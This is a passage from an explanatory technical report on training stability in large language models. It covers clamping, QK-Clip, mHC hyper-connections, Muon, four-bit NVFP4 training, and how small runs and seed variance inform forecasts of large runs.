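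DeepSeek's engineers say they have no full theory of why these techniques work, so other developers have to find the right limit and delay for their own models by trial and error. DeepSeek reports that neither technique harmed its model's performance. Other teams' experiments are a better test of whether clamping is harmless, because they compared models with and without it.

### When clamping helps and when it hurts

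StepFun's experiments support DeepSeek's choice. When a few experts' outputs began to explode, rescaling the experts' weights only delayed the problem, while clamping the signals inside the experts stopped it. The training loss was practically the same with either method as with neither.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, also found that clamping did not lower benchmark scores. They trained models with 7.9 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, and both the clamped and the unclamped version averaged 40.4 percent across 17 tests. But clamping was less effective against spikes in another of their runs, which used 8-bit numbers. The unclamped model began to spike soon after step 76,200, and the clamped one followed at about step 77,000.

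The Ant Group team proposes replacing SwiGLU with a function that grows more slowly. If SwiGLU's two input signals are both 100, the new function gives about 350 instead of 10,000. Switching to it partway through the 8-bit run removed the spikes, but the engineers did not test it from the start. In a small model, the new function raised the final loss from 1.910 to 1.912.

The position of the clamp matters a great deal. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, clamped the residual stream, the running signal to which every layer adds its output. In their 2-billion-parameter model, a limit of 1,000 caused frequent spikes and raised the final loss by 0.006. With a limit of 100 or less, training diverged early.

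Their explanation is that the model needs some of these outliers. Normalization divides the whole signal by its typical size, so one huge value makes all the others smaller. Models learn to use outliers to adjust the size of the other values, and clamping interferes with this. When the researchers gave the attention layers a separate way to make this adjustment, the loss fell by 0.007 even without a clamp. They could then clamp values at a limit as tight as 10 without training failing, and this raised the loss by only 0.003. Outliers inside the experts may be mostly harmful, but a developer can't assume that about every large value in a model.

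### The hidden price of caution

Restarts and discarded steps are easy to find in a training log, but the progress lost to an unnecessarily low learning rate doesn't appear there, because each step looks normal even though it improves the model less.

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that the loss of its models of molecules jumped during training and did not recover. A much lower learning rate prevented the jumps, but the models learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. The researchers eventually stabilised training by other means.

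Language models show a similar pattern. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) compares several safeguards on models with about 100 million parameters. At a learning rate of 0.0003, all the safeguards performed about equally well. Results were much better at higher rates, but QK-Clip became unstable at 0.03. A good safeguard can therefore help more by allowing a higher learning rate than by preventing spikes.

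Steps that briefly raise the loss can still be worthwhile. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested this with Muon, an optimizer that DeepSeek and StepFun use instead of Adam for most of their models' parameters. The researchers continued training two partly trained models, with 22 million and 130 million parameters, with the learning rate halved, unchanged or doubled. Doubling the rate made the loss more likely to rise at first, but it gave both models their lowest validation loss by the end.

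Lowering the learning rate may also improve stability less than expected, because the curvature tends to rise until it reaches the new limit. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) examined saved checkpoints of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At many checkpoints, simulated training stayed stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at slightly higher ones, so these ordinary runs were already close to the limit. Runs with the smallest batch size or extreme learning rates were not.

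### Is the cheapest run the one without spikes?

These results suggest that a developer could be better off accepting some spikes. Suppose a run at a high learning rate takes N steps to reach a target loss, plus another dN steps that rollbacks discard. A cautious run has no rollbacks but learns more slowly, so it takes N(1 + s) steps. The cautious run uses less compute only if s is less than d.

For example, if the faster run needs 400,000 steps and rollbacks discard another 3 percent, it takes 412,000 steps in total. A cautious run that needs 5 percent more than the original 400,000 takes 420,000 steps, so it costs more even though its loss curve looks better.

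The argument fails if spikes start only above the learning rate at which the model learns fastest, because the best rate is then also safe. The argument also leaves out engineers' time, any lasting harm from spikes, and the small chance that a run never recovers. On a flagship run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, a developer might reasonably pay a few percent to avoid that risk.

Spikes can also be a sign that the model is learning badly. *CAST* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a study done at the Chinese company Meituan, compared ten ways of limiting gradients. Each run trained the same 19-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 84 billion tokens with the same learning rate. The team counted a gradient spike whenever the norm before clipping was more than twice its recent median. The table shows five of the ten methods and a variant of CAST, the team's own method.

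| Method | What it limits | Gradient spikes | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Each matrix, based on its own history | 1 | 1.874 |
| AGC | Gradients relative to the size of the weights | 52 | 1.886 |
| AdaGC | Each block of parameters, based on its own history | 6 | 1.887 |
| Ordinary clipping | The whole gradient | 38 | 1.896 |
| GradPower | Nothing directly, but raises each entry to a power | 422 | 1.914 |
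| CAST with a fixed threshold | Each matrix, with the same limit throughout | 6 | 1.922 |

The method with the fewest spikes had the lowest loss, and of the ten main methods, the one with the most spikes had the highest. Between these extremes, spike count was only loosely related to loss. AGC had almost nine times as many spikes as AdaGC but did about equally well. The variant with a fixed threshold had few spikes, fewer than ordinary clipping, but the worst result of all, because it constantly shrank useful gradients.

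Each CAST step took about 2 percent longer than a step of the simpler methods, but CAST needed 7.2 percent fewer steps to match the best competitor's final training loss, so it took roughly 5.5 percent less time. Each method had only one run, so small differences may be chance, and the spikes were in the gradient, not the loss. The experiment supports using better clipping, but because it used a single learning rate, it can't show whether a higher rate with more spikes would have taken even less time.

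The learning rate schedule matters too. The K2 Team suspects that holding the rate constant at its peak spreads spikes through the whole run, and its other models give this some support. In the runs with a constant rate, between 43 and 67 percent of the spikes came in the first 40 percent of training, compared with the 40 percent expected if spikes were equally likely at every step. In the one run whose rate declined, nearly all the spikes came early, and the rate had fallen below 20 percent of its peak by the time a fifth of the training was left.

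Other developers' experience fits this explanation. DeepSeek also held V4's learning rate at its peak for most of training and had repeated spikes, while StepFun lowered its rate along a cosine curve and had one. But these models differ in size and design, and the K2 run with the declining rate was also on the team's smallest model. Training the same large model with each schedule would settle the question, especially if the results included the final loss and the number of discarded steps.

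The learning rate alone also explains little of the spiking in the K2 models. The team's small experiments suggested that the best rate falls with the square root of the number of active parameters. Adjusted for size by that rule, the flagship had the lowest rate of the six models, about 20 percent below that of the 36-billion-parameter model. Yet the flagship spiked constantly, and the 36-billion-parameter model had the fewest spikes. One difference is that the smaller model normalizes its signals in two separate groups, which lowers the largest possible normalized value to 36, from about 78 in the flagship. But grouping can't fully explain the spikes either, because the 7-billion-parameter model has four groups and spiked more than 400 times.

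## Does stability make cheaper model designs usable?

Developers have trained some of the largest published models with designs that caused spikes or runaway signals in earlier tests. They expected hyper-connections, the Muon optimizer and four-bit arithmetic to save computing, and added a stabiliser to each before relying on it in a large run. The savings look larger than the amount of computing most developers report wasting on loss spikes. It is less clear how much of the savings depends on the stabilisers, because developers rarely train the unstabilised version at full size to see whether it fails.

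### Hyper-connections and mHC

In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to the signal it receives:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(xₗ)

The original signal therefore reaches every later layer unchanged, which helps to keep deep networks stable. Hyper-connections replace the single signal with several parallel streams (DeepSeek uses four), so x becomes a table with one row per stream. Each layer then computes

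xₗ₊₁ = Aₗxₗ + bₗᵀF(cₗxₗ)

Here cₗ blends the streams into one input for the layer, bₗ distributes the layer's output among the streams, and the matrix Aₗ mixes the streams with one another. The model learns all three. The layer still processes a single signal, so the amount of arithmetic hardly changes.

The mixing matrix provides most of the benefit. *mHC* reports a preliminary test in which learning only the mixing matrix lowered the loss by 0.022, and learning the other two parts as well lowered it by another 0.005. But the mixing matrix is also the part that can make training unstable, because the network multiplies the original signal by one such matrix after another.

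Suppose a model has two streams, and the mixing matrix has the rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), so each stream keeps its own signal and adds a fifth of the other's. Signals of 10 and 2 become 10.4 and 4, so the total rises from 12 to 14.4. Every layer multiplies the total by 1.2, so after 44 layers it is about 3,000 times as large.

DeepSeek saw growth of this size in a model with 27 billion parameters. Its engineers multiplied the mixing matrices together and defined the gain as the largest sum of absolute values in any row or column of the product. The gain peaked near 3,000. The loss surged around step 12,000, and the gradients became unstable at the same time.

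DeepSeek fixes this by making every mixing matrix doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to 1. In the two-stream example, the rows could be (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Signals of 10 and 2 then become 8.4 and 3.6, which still add up to 12. Applying the matrix twice is the same as applying one with rows (0.68, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.68), which is also doubly stochastic. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is always doubly stochastic, so the mixing can't amplify the signal, however many layers the model has.

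To build such a matrix, the software makes all the entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The result is only approximate, and in the 27-billion-parameter model the gain across all the layers reached about 1.6 instead of exactly 1. Wang and Qiu (2026), in *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, warn that 20 rounds may be too few when the entries differ greatly in size, which would weaken the guarantee. Their method is far more accurate and more than 20 times as fast on large batches, so this part of the stabiliser should take less time to run.

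### What mHC gained

With four streams, the chips have to move more data. By DeepSeek's count, plain hyper-connections read and write about 11 times as many numbers between layers as ordinary connections do. DeepSeek's engineers merged operations to reduce this traffic, and mHC added 6.7 percent to training time, slightly more than the 6.27 percent that SiliconANGLE reported. Much of that overhead probably comes from the extra streams, which hyper-connections need with or without the constraint.

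The 27-billion-parameter mHC model finished with a loss 0.021 below that of the same model with ordinary connections. DeepSeek also compared the benchmark scores of all three versions:

| Benchmark | Ordinary connections | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
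| MATH (competition maths) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| Average | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

Despite its loss surge, the unconstrained model still beat the ordinary one by an average of 3.6 points, about four-fifths of mHC's 4.5-point gain. At this size, the instability made hyper-connections somewhat less useful but not unusable. The argument for the constraint therefore depends on what happens in larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* states that training with plain hyper-connections often becomes numerically unstable when a model stacks many layers, but it gives no full-size comparison.

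DeepSeek doesn't say how much computing mHC saves, but a scaling law gives a rough idea. Suppose the loss follows

L = E + kC^(−α),

where C is the training compute, E is a floor that no amount of computing can get below, and k and α are constants. I​f α is 0.15, close to what the widely used Chinchilla scaling law implies, and the ordinary model's loss is 0.5 above the floor, then matching mHC would take

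(0.5 / 0.479)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.33

times as much computing. Dividing by 1.067 for the slower steps leaves a compute multiplier of about 1.25. The answer depends heavily on the assumed distance from the floor. With 0.8 instead of 0.5 the multiplier would be about 1.1, and with 0.3 it would be about 1.5. DeepSeek also found that mHC's advantage shrank slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters, so the multiplier may be lower for the largest models.

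DeepSeek later used mHC in the 1.6-trillion-parameter version of V4, which still had repeated spikes during training because the constraint removed only one of several sources of instability.

The South Korean company Motif Technologies found that it needed to change mHC for the model described in *Motif 3*, which has 314 billion parameters and 53 layers. The doubly stochastic constraint limits how the streams mix, but the weights that distribute each layer's output among the streams can be as high as 2. Any weight above 1 amplifies the output, and over many layers this led to a build-up of outliers. Motif gradually lowered the maximum weight from 2 to 1 during pre-training, which kept the original behaviour early on and removed the amplification later. DeepSeek kept the maximum at 2 for V4, so the problem may depend on other details of a model as well as its depth.

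### Muon and QK-Clip

Adam adjusts its step separately for each parameter, while Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once. Muon keeps a running sum of the matrix's gradients, then replaces that sum with a similar matrix that changes the weights equally strongly in every direction. If the gradients would move the weights by 10 units in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon makes the two moves the same size. The model can then learn from weak patterns that a few strong ones would otherwise obscure.

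*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, says that Muon "substantially outperforms" AdamW, a standard version of Adam, with the same model size, data and compute. The claim is based on Moonshot's experiments with an earlier model, Moonlight, and the K2 report doesn't convert the advantage into a compute multiplier.

Muon also made attention logits grow faster. When Moonshot trained a mixture-of-experts model with 53 billion parameters, the largest logit soon passed 1,000. Moonshot's engineers usually see large loss spikes and sometimes divergence at that level. They suspect that Muon's evenly spread updates are more likely than Adam's to reinforce directions in which the weights are already large.

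QK-Clip deals with this after each optimizer step. For every attention head, a unit that computes its own set of attention scores, the software looks up the largest logit S from that step. If S is above a limit τ, it multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √γ, where

γ = τ / S.

K2 used a limit of 100. If a head's largest logit is 400, γ is 0.25, so the software halves both the query and key weights, and the same inputs would now give a logit of 100. Attention already computes these logits, so finding the largest adds little work. In K2's compressed form of attention, all the heads share one part of the key, so the software leaves that part alone and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full γ.

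In K2's run, 12.7 percent of the heads went over the limit at least once during the first 70,000 steps. After that, none did, so QK-Clip had no further effect. The run covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

Here Muon's gain is easy to separate from QK-Clip's. Moonshot trained two small models, one with plain Muon and one with QK-Clip added at a strict limit of 30, and their loss curves were almost the same. QK-Clip doesn't make a model learn faster, so it is useful only if training with Muon would have failed without it.

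The evidence for that is indirect. Moonshot reports runaway logits in the 53-billion-parameter test, but it doesn't report a full-size K2 run without QK-Clip. Large logits also don't always mean that training is unstable. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a widely used open model, and found that its largest logit was about 4,800 before further training. More than 25 of its attention heads exceeded K2's limit of 100. The largest logit then stayed within 1 percent of its starting value during further training with either AdamW or Muon. Fine-tuning is much gentler than pre-training, but the result suggests that rapid growth is a better warning sign than size alone.

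Developers can control attention logits in other ways. Moonshot ruled out query-key normalization for K2 because of the model's compressed attention keys. DeepSeek designed V4's attention to allow direct normalization of the queries and compressed keys, and therefore used Muon without QK-Clip. Muon probably needs some limit on attention logits at this scale, but that limit doesn't have to be QK-Clip.

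DeepSeek, StepFun and Motif have all adopted Muon, and Motif uses it with QK-Clip. Moonshot has stayed with Muon. *Kimi K3*, a set of outside research notes on K2's 2026 successor, lists a version called Per-Head Muon. Adoption by rival companies is good evidence that they find Muon worthwhile, but it doesn't show how much computing they save.

### Arithmetic with fewer bits

A chip can multiply and move numbers faster when they have fewer bits. Developers have therefore gone from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, then to 8-bit formats (FP8) and recently to 4-bit formats such as Nvidia's NVFP4. Each reduction saves time but makes rounding errors larger.

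Eight-bit training has reached production models despite the failures Anand and Su found in their small ones. They note reports that Meta's Llama 4 and Cohere's Command A both used FP8. Their small models trained stably if they kept the activations in 16 bits, or if they rounded numbers only when computing the model's output, not its gradients. With 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the loss was close to that of full 16-bit training. Both remedies give up some of the speed gained from 8-bit training.

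NVFP4 leaves far less room for error. Apart from its sign, each number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, multiplied by a scale that it shares with its block. Nvidia's engineers use several methods to make such coarse numbers workable:

- Random rotations spread outliers across a block. A block of 8, 0, 0 and 0 can become 4, 4, 4 and 4, which needs a smaller scale and so leaves finer steps for the other values.
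- Stochastic rounding removes bias from the gradients. A value of 2.4 becomes 2 with a probability of 60 percent and 3 with a probability of 40 percent, so the average is still 2.4.
- The most sensitive layers, including the last 15 percent of the network, stay in 16 bits.

Some of these safeguards are essential. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a 30,000-step run without the rotations or the 16-bit exemption. The loss spiked repeatedly and ended at 2.442, compared with 2.347 for Nvidia's full recipe. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) tested an improved recipe on an 8-billion-parameter model. Training diverged after more than 300 billion tokens when every layer was in four bits, but reached a trillion tokens when the last 15 percent of the network was in 16 bits.

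The team also found that a short test could reveal a recipe that fails badly but couldn't identify the best one. In another model, the ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first.

### What four-bit training saves

The measured speedup is modest. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that a small model trained about 20 percent faster with NVFP4 than with 16-bit arithmetic. Only the main matrix multiplications used four bits, while the optimizer kept its own copy of the weights in 32 bits. The plan was also to switch to 16 bits after about 4.5 trillion of 6 trillion tokens, which would cut total training time by only about 13 percent.

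The speedup also depends on the hardware. DeepSeek stores V4's expert weights in 4 bits but multiplies them by 8-bit numbers, and current chips have the same peak speed for this combination as for 8 bits in both. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could make the combination a third more efficient.

Any loss of quality reduces the saving further. In the trillion-token runs by Agrusa and colleagues, the best recipe's final training loss was as much as 1.2 percent higher than with 16-bit arithmetic for the 8-billion-parameter model, and as much as 0.81 percent higher for a 30-billion-parameter model. Gaps this small can cancel out the speedup. Suppose the 16-bit loss is 1.3, and that it is again 0.5 above the floor with an α of 0.15. Closing a 1.2 percent gap would then take about 23 percent more training compute, slightly more than a 20 percent speedup provides. Closing a 0.4 percent gap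 would take about 7 percent more, leaving a net multiplier of about 1.12.

Nvidia reports a gap below 0.4 percent between four-bit and 16-bit training for its largest four-bit run. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the run, which trained a 550-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, as the largest demonstration of stable and accurate NVFP4 training so far. To estimate the gap, the engineers copied the model at three points in the run and continued training each copy in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens. This took less compute than training the whole model twice, but it can't show how good a model trained in 16 bits from the start would have been.

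The same report describes two divergences. One came at around 8 trillion tokens, after the engineers started summing the output layer's gradients in 16 bits instead of 32 to reduce traffic between chips. Nemotron has two extra components that predict tokens further ahead, and each counts for a twentieth as much as the main prediction in training, so their small contributions to the sums were lost to rounding. In bfloat16, for example, 1 + 0.003 rounds back to 1. The engineers rolled training back and returned to 32-bit sums, and training became stable again.

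The other divergence, at around 16 trillion tokens, remains unexplained. Switching everything to 16 bits didn't stop it, which suggests that four-bit rounding wasn't the immediate cause. But Anand and Su found that a late switch to higher precision only postponed failure in their simplified model, so earlier rounding errors could still have contributed. There had been other warning signs: the signals in Nemotron's early layers began growing at about 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked at about 11 trillion, while the first expert layer's routing became increasingly uneven.

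The engineers rolled the run back to about 15 trillion tokens and immediately began lowering the learning rate, which avoided the divergence. They also cut the planned length of the run to 20 trillion tokens. The rollback alone discarded roughly a trillion tokens of training, or 5 percent of the final run. If four-bit arithmetic partly caused the divergence, this lost training should count against its savings.

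Nvidia's smaller *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trained in NVFP4 for longer, up to 25 trillion tokens. Nvidia describes the run as stable, but by the end 7 percent of the model's parameters had gradients of exactly zero. In a test on another model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as 16-bit arithmetic. A parameter with a zero gradient gets no training signal from that step, so the model can learn slightly less even when its loss curve is stable.

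### Who gets the credit?

If removing either the design or its stabiliser would eliminate the saving, crediting each with the full amount would count it twice. One way to avoid this is the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It credits each part with the average saving it adds across every order in which a developer could add the parts.

For example, in the average benchmark scores for *mHC*, adding hyper-connections first contributes 3.6 points, and adding the constraint then contributes another 0.9. If the developer adds the constraint first, it contributes nothing, because with a single stream it leaves the ordinary connection unchanged. Hyper-connections then contribute all 4.5 points. Averaged over the two orders, hyper-connections account for about 90 percent of the gain and the constraint for 10 percent.

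The split of credit changes if plain hyper-connections would ruin a larger run. The developer would then use ordinary connections unless it had both parts. Whichever part it added last would contribute the whole gain, so each would get half the credit.

The value of stability depends heavily on how much credit the constraint gets for the gain. A compute multiplier of 1.25, the central estimate for mHC, saves 20 percent of a run's compute. If the constraint gets half the credit (on a logarithmic scale, because multipliers compound), it accounts for a multiplier of about 1.12, or a saving of nearly 11 percent. That is more than most developers report losing to rollbacks. If it gets a tenth of the credit, it accounts for a saving of only about 2 percent.

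Even half may be too generous if another stable design would have worked as well. One possible alternative is Attention Residuals, which Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses in place of standard residual connections, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. K3 was the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi, Moonshot's website. If Attention Residuals saves as much computing as mHC does, a developer without DeepSeek's constraint would lose very little. The two companies haven't published a comparison on the same model and data.

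Large runs also combine many changes, which makes the effect of any one hard to isolate. Moonshot estimates that K2's large number of experts cut the computing needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.69, compared with a design that had a sixth as many. K2 used Muon and QK-Clip together, and DeepSeek-V4 combined Muon and mHC with several other stabilisers. Retraining each model without one of its stabilisers would show how much that stabiliser helped, but at full size the experiment could cost as much as the original run.

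## How well can small runs predict a large one?

Developers can often forecast a large model's final loss from runs that used a thousandth of the compute or less. They are worse at forecasting its abilities, and no forecast accounts for software faults that appear only at full scale. Accuracy matters because few developers can afford to train a frontier model twice, so they have to choose almost all the settings for the final run based on small experiments.

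### Extrapolating the loss

The usual forecast relies on the same kind of scaling law as the estimate of mHC's savings:

L(C) = E + kC^(−α)

The developer trains several small models in the same way, finds the floor E and the constants k and α that fit their final losses, and uses these values to predict the loss for a much larger amount of compute C.

Suppose three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of computing and reach losses of 2.500, 2.208 and 2.001. A curve with E = 1.5, k = 1 and α = 0.15 passes through all three. For a run of 1,000,000 units, it forecasts

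1.5 + 1,000,000^(−0.15) = 1.626.

Suppose the 100-unit run had ended at 2.003, only 0.1 percent higher. The curve through the three points would then have a floor of 1.523 and forecast a loss of 1.639. An error of 0.002 in one small run would therefore change the forecast by 0.013. That is less than 1 percent of the loss, but on the original curve a run could reach 1.639 with about half the compute. Developers reduce the risk of such errors by fitting the curve to many runs instead of three.

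The form of the curve matters even more. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published scaling laws and finds that nearly all studies get an exponent of about 0.05 when they leave out the floor. The part of the loss above the floor shrinks faster, with an exponent of about 0.154. In the example, a law without a floor fits all three small runs to within 1 percent but predicts a loss of 1.28 for the large run, which is impossible if the floor is 1.5.

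OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success. OpenAI fitted a scaling law, which included a minimum loss that more compute could not reduce, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the large run began, without using any of that run's results, and the actual loss was close to the prediction. The report gives no figure for the error, and the prediction was tested only on the company's own code.

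OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. On another test, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had scored lower than smaller ones before GPT-4 reversed the trend.

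### Transferring the settings

Using a scaling law to predict a large run means assuming that the run will be as well tuned as the small ones. OpenAI said it worked on predictability mainly because it could not tune a model as large as GPT-4 by trying many settings.

The learning rate is the hardest setting to transfer because the best value depends on the model's width. Each unit in a layer adds up signals from all the units in the layer before, and the Adam optimizer changes every weight by roughly the learning rate. If those changes all push the output in the same direction, the output of a layer 16 times as wide changes about 16 times as much in one step. The maximal-update parametrization, or muP, compensates by dividing the learning rate for such layers by 16 and adjusting the starting weights to match. If a model 256 units wide learns best at a rate of 0.016, muP gives 0.001 for one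 4,096 units wide.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) tuned the settings on a model with 40 million parameters, then rescaled them for one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7 percent as much computing as the large run, while testing even two settings at full size would have taken twice as much as that run.

Width is only part of the problem, because the best settings also depend on the batch size and the amount of data. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of models at the chip company Cerebras to find rules for these. They combined several settings into one number, the timescale:

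τ = B / (ηλD)

Here B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the total number of training tokens. Weight decay slowly erases old updates, and τ is roughly the share of the run whose updates remain in the weights. The 70-billion-parameter model in *K2-V2* used batches of 9.8 million tokens, a learning rate of 0.00015, a weight decay of 0.05 and 12.25 trillion training tokens, so τ was about 0.107.

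Bergsma and colleagues found that the best τ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training tokens per parameter, so quadrupling a model's training data halves the best τ. The rule held for a run with 1,000 times the compute of a small model used to fit it. Getting τ right by tuning the weight decay brought a modest gain. In a 610-million-parameter model, it lowered the loss by about 1 percent at the largest batch size and not at all at a medium one.

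Their rule for batch size tells a developer what it costs to finish sooner. Larger batches let more chips work in parallel, but the model then needs more data to reach the same loss:

D = D_min (1 + B/B_crit)

Training with a batch of the critical size, B_crit, takes twice the minimum number of tokens, while a batch a tenth that size takes 10 percent more than the minimum. The critical size grows with the amount of training data but hardly depends on model size, so developers can estimate it from small models.

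For *K2-V2*, a scaling law suggested batches of 1,136 sequences, but the K2 Team used 1,200 to suit the number of chips. It based the learning rate partly on what Meta had used for a Llama model of the same size. In a pilot with 257 million parameters, lowering the learning rate to zero gave a loss of 2.815, compared with 2.845 when the rate was lowered only to a tenth of its peak. In the full run, however, the loss stopped improving once the rate fell below 1 percent of its peak, so the team changed the schedule to hold the rate there.

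### Loss curves that collapse

A scaling law predicts only a run's final loss. Engineers also want to know halfway through whether a run is on course, which requires predicting the shape of the loss curve.

*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) found that well-tuned small models of different sizes follow almost the same curve after rescaling. The differences between sizes were smaller than those between repeated runs of one model, and poorly scaled settings broke the pattern. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended this to language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. They divided the loss at each point by the final loss:

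ℓ(t) = L(t) / L(T)

The curves of different models collapsed onto a single curve if the models had the same learning-rate schedule, number of tokens per parameter and τ. Meta's Llama 2 models differed in the last two, and their curves didn't collapse. *Abra* (2026) reports a similar collapse in six image-generating models.

During a run, the engineers estimate the final loss L(T) by aligning the loss curve with a small model's, usually between 25 and 50 percent of training. Suppose the small model's loss after 40 percent of training was 1.08 times its final loss, and the large model's loss at that point is 2.16. The large run should then end at a loss of 2.00. If the small model's loss after 60 percent of training was 1.05 times its final loss, the large model's loss at that point should be 2.10, and a loss of 2.13 would be a reason to investigate.

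Bergsma and colleagues used such a comparison to find a fault in a 1.8-billion-parameter run. Comparing the run with a 500-million-parameter model showed that the trouble had begun around 60 percent of the way through training, when the job restarted on a different set of machines. The loss visibly rose only after 90 percent, which could have led the engineers to look for repetitive data late in the run. The cause was a numerical bug in the code that computed the loss, and the bug appeared only when each chip processed certain amounts of data at a time. After fixing it, the engineers restarted from a point before the fault, and the run followed the expected curve.

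The engineers seem to have made this comparison after the loss had risen, so it mainly saved them time finding the bug. An automatic alarm might also have reduced the amount of wasted training, but it would need to allow for some deviation, because the larger models with the most data per parameter also left the common curve late in training although nothing was broken. Their loss had improved unusually fast on the training data but as expected on new text.

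### The K2 Team's test

*K2-Horizon* contains the largest published test of collapse. The K2 Team trained four models, with 3.7, 7, 32 and 36 billion parameters, on 22 trillion tokens each. The models' rescaled curves nearly coincided, even though only the largest is a mixture-of-experts model.

The K2 Team divided each model's loss by its median loss over the last 1 percent of steps, so every curve had to end at about 1, even if the model finished far worse than forecast. The test therefore supports using a small model to monitor a large one, but it doesn't show that the team could have forecast any model's final loss.

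Pairs of models saw their data in the same order, so some of the bumps in their curves would match anyway. The models also didn't meet the Cerebras team's conditions. All four used the same amount of data, so the smallest saw about 5,800 tokens per parameter and the 32-billion-parameter model about 680, and the K2 Team adjusted τ accordingly. The collapse may therefore be more robust than the Cerebras experiments suggested. But the K2 Team judged the agreement from a chart and gives no measure of the remaining differences, which could matter to an engineer looking for a deviation of 1 percent.

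### How much of a difference is luck?

Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds end with slightly different results. The seed sets the starting parameters and often the order of the data. An improvement smaller than this variation may be due to chance.

The loss varies a lot between repeats of a very small run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 for models with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. Changing just the starting parameters or just the data order produced nearly as much variation as changing both. The variation is much smaller in long runs. Agrusa and colleagues trained two models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, three times each on a trillion tokens, and each model's final losses differed by at most 0.064 percent.

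If a developer trains n models with each of two methods, and σ is the standard deviation between seeds, the difference between the averages should exceed

1.96 × σ × √(2/n)

to have less than a 5 percent probability of being luck. With one run per method, that is about 2.8σ, or 0.023 for the very small models. For the trillion-token runs it is roughly 0.1 percent of the loss, though three runs give only a rough estimate of σ.

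Benchmark scores are noisier. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. The table shows the formula's results for their measurements.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation, in points | Difference needed with one run per method | With four runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
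| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.41 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.45 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.80 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.11 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 2.15 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

These thresholds help in judging DeepSeek's results for mHC, if its 27-billion-parameter models varied about as much. The gains over ordinary connections were 1.0 points on HellaSwag, 2.0 on PIQA and 3.3 on TriviaQA, all above the thresholds. The gains over unconstrained hyper-connections on the same benchmarks were 0.4, 0.6 and 1.3 points, and only the TriviaQA gain narrowly exceeds its threshold.

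Benchmarks can also be too noisy to show a real improvement in loss. The best four-bit recipe that Agrusa and colleagues tested lowered the final loss of two models by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points relative to Nvidia's earlier recipe, well beyond the variation between seeds. But only two of the 12 benchmark results for these models differed by more than the noise.

Developers can reduce the noise without training many more models by using the same seeds for both methods. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model ranged from 54.0 to 54.5 across three seeds, while the gain from the new method was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Developers can also look at how much the score fluctuates near the end of a single run. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues found that benchmarks with large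 fluctuations between checkpoints also varied most between seeds.

Rare failures are harder to allow for. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 training runs of small models with different random seeds. Most of the runs behaved alike, but a few were outliers. A developer that trains its flagship model only once can't know in advance whether that run will be an outlier.

### What a loss forecast leaves out

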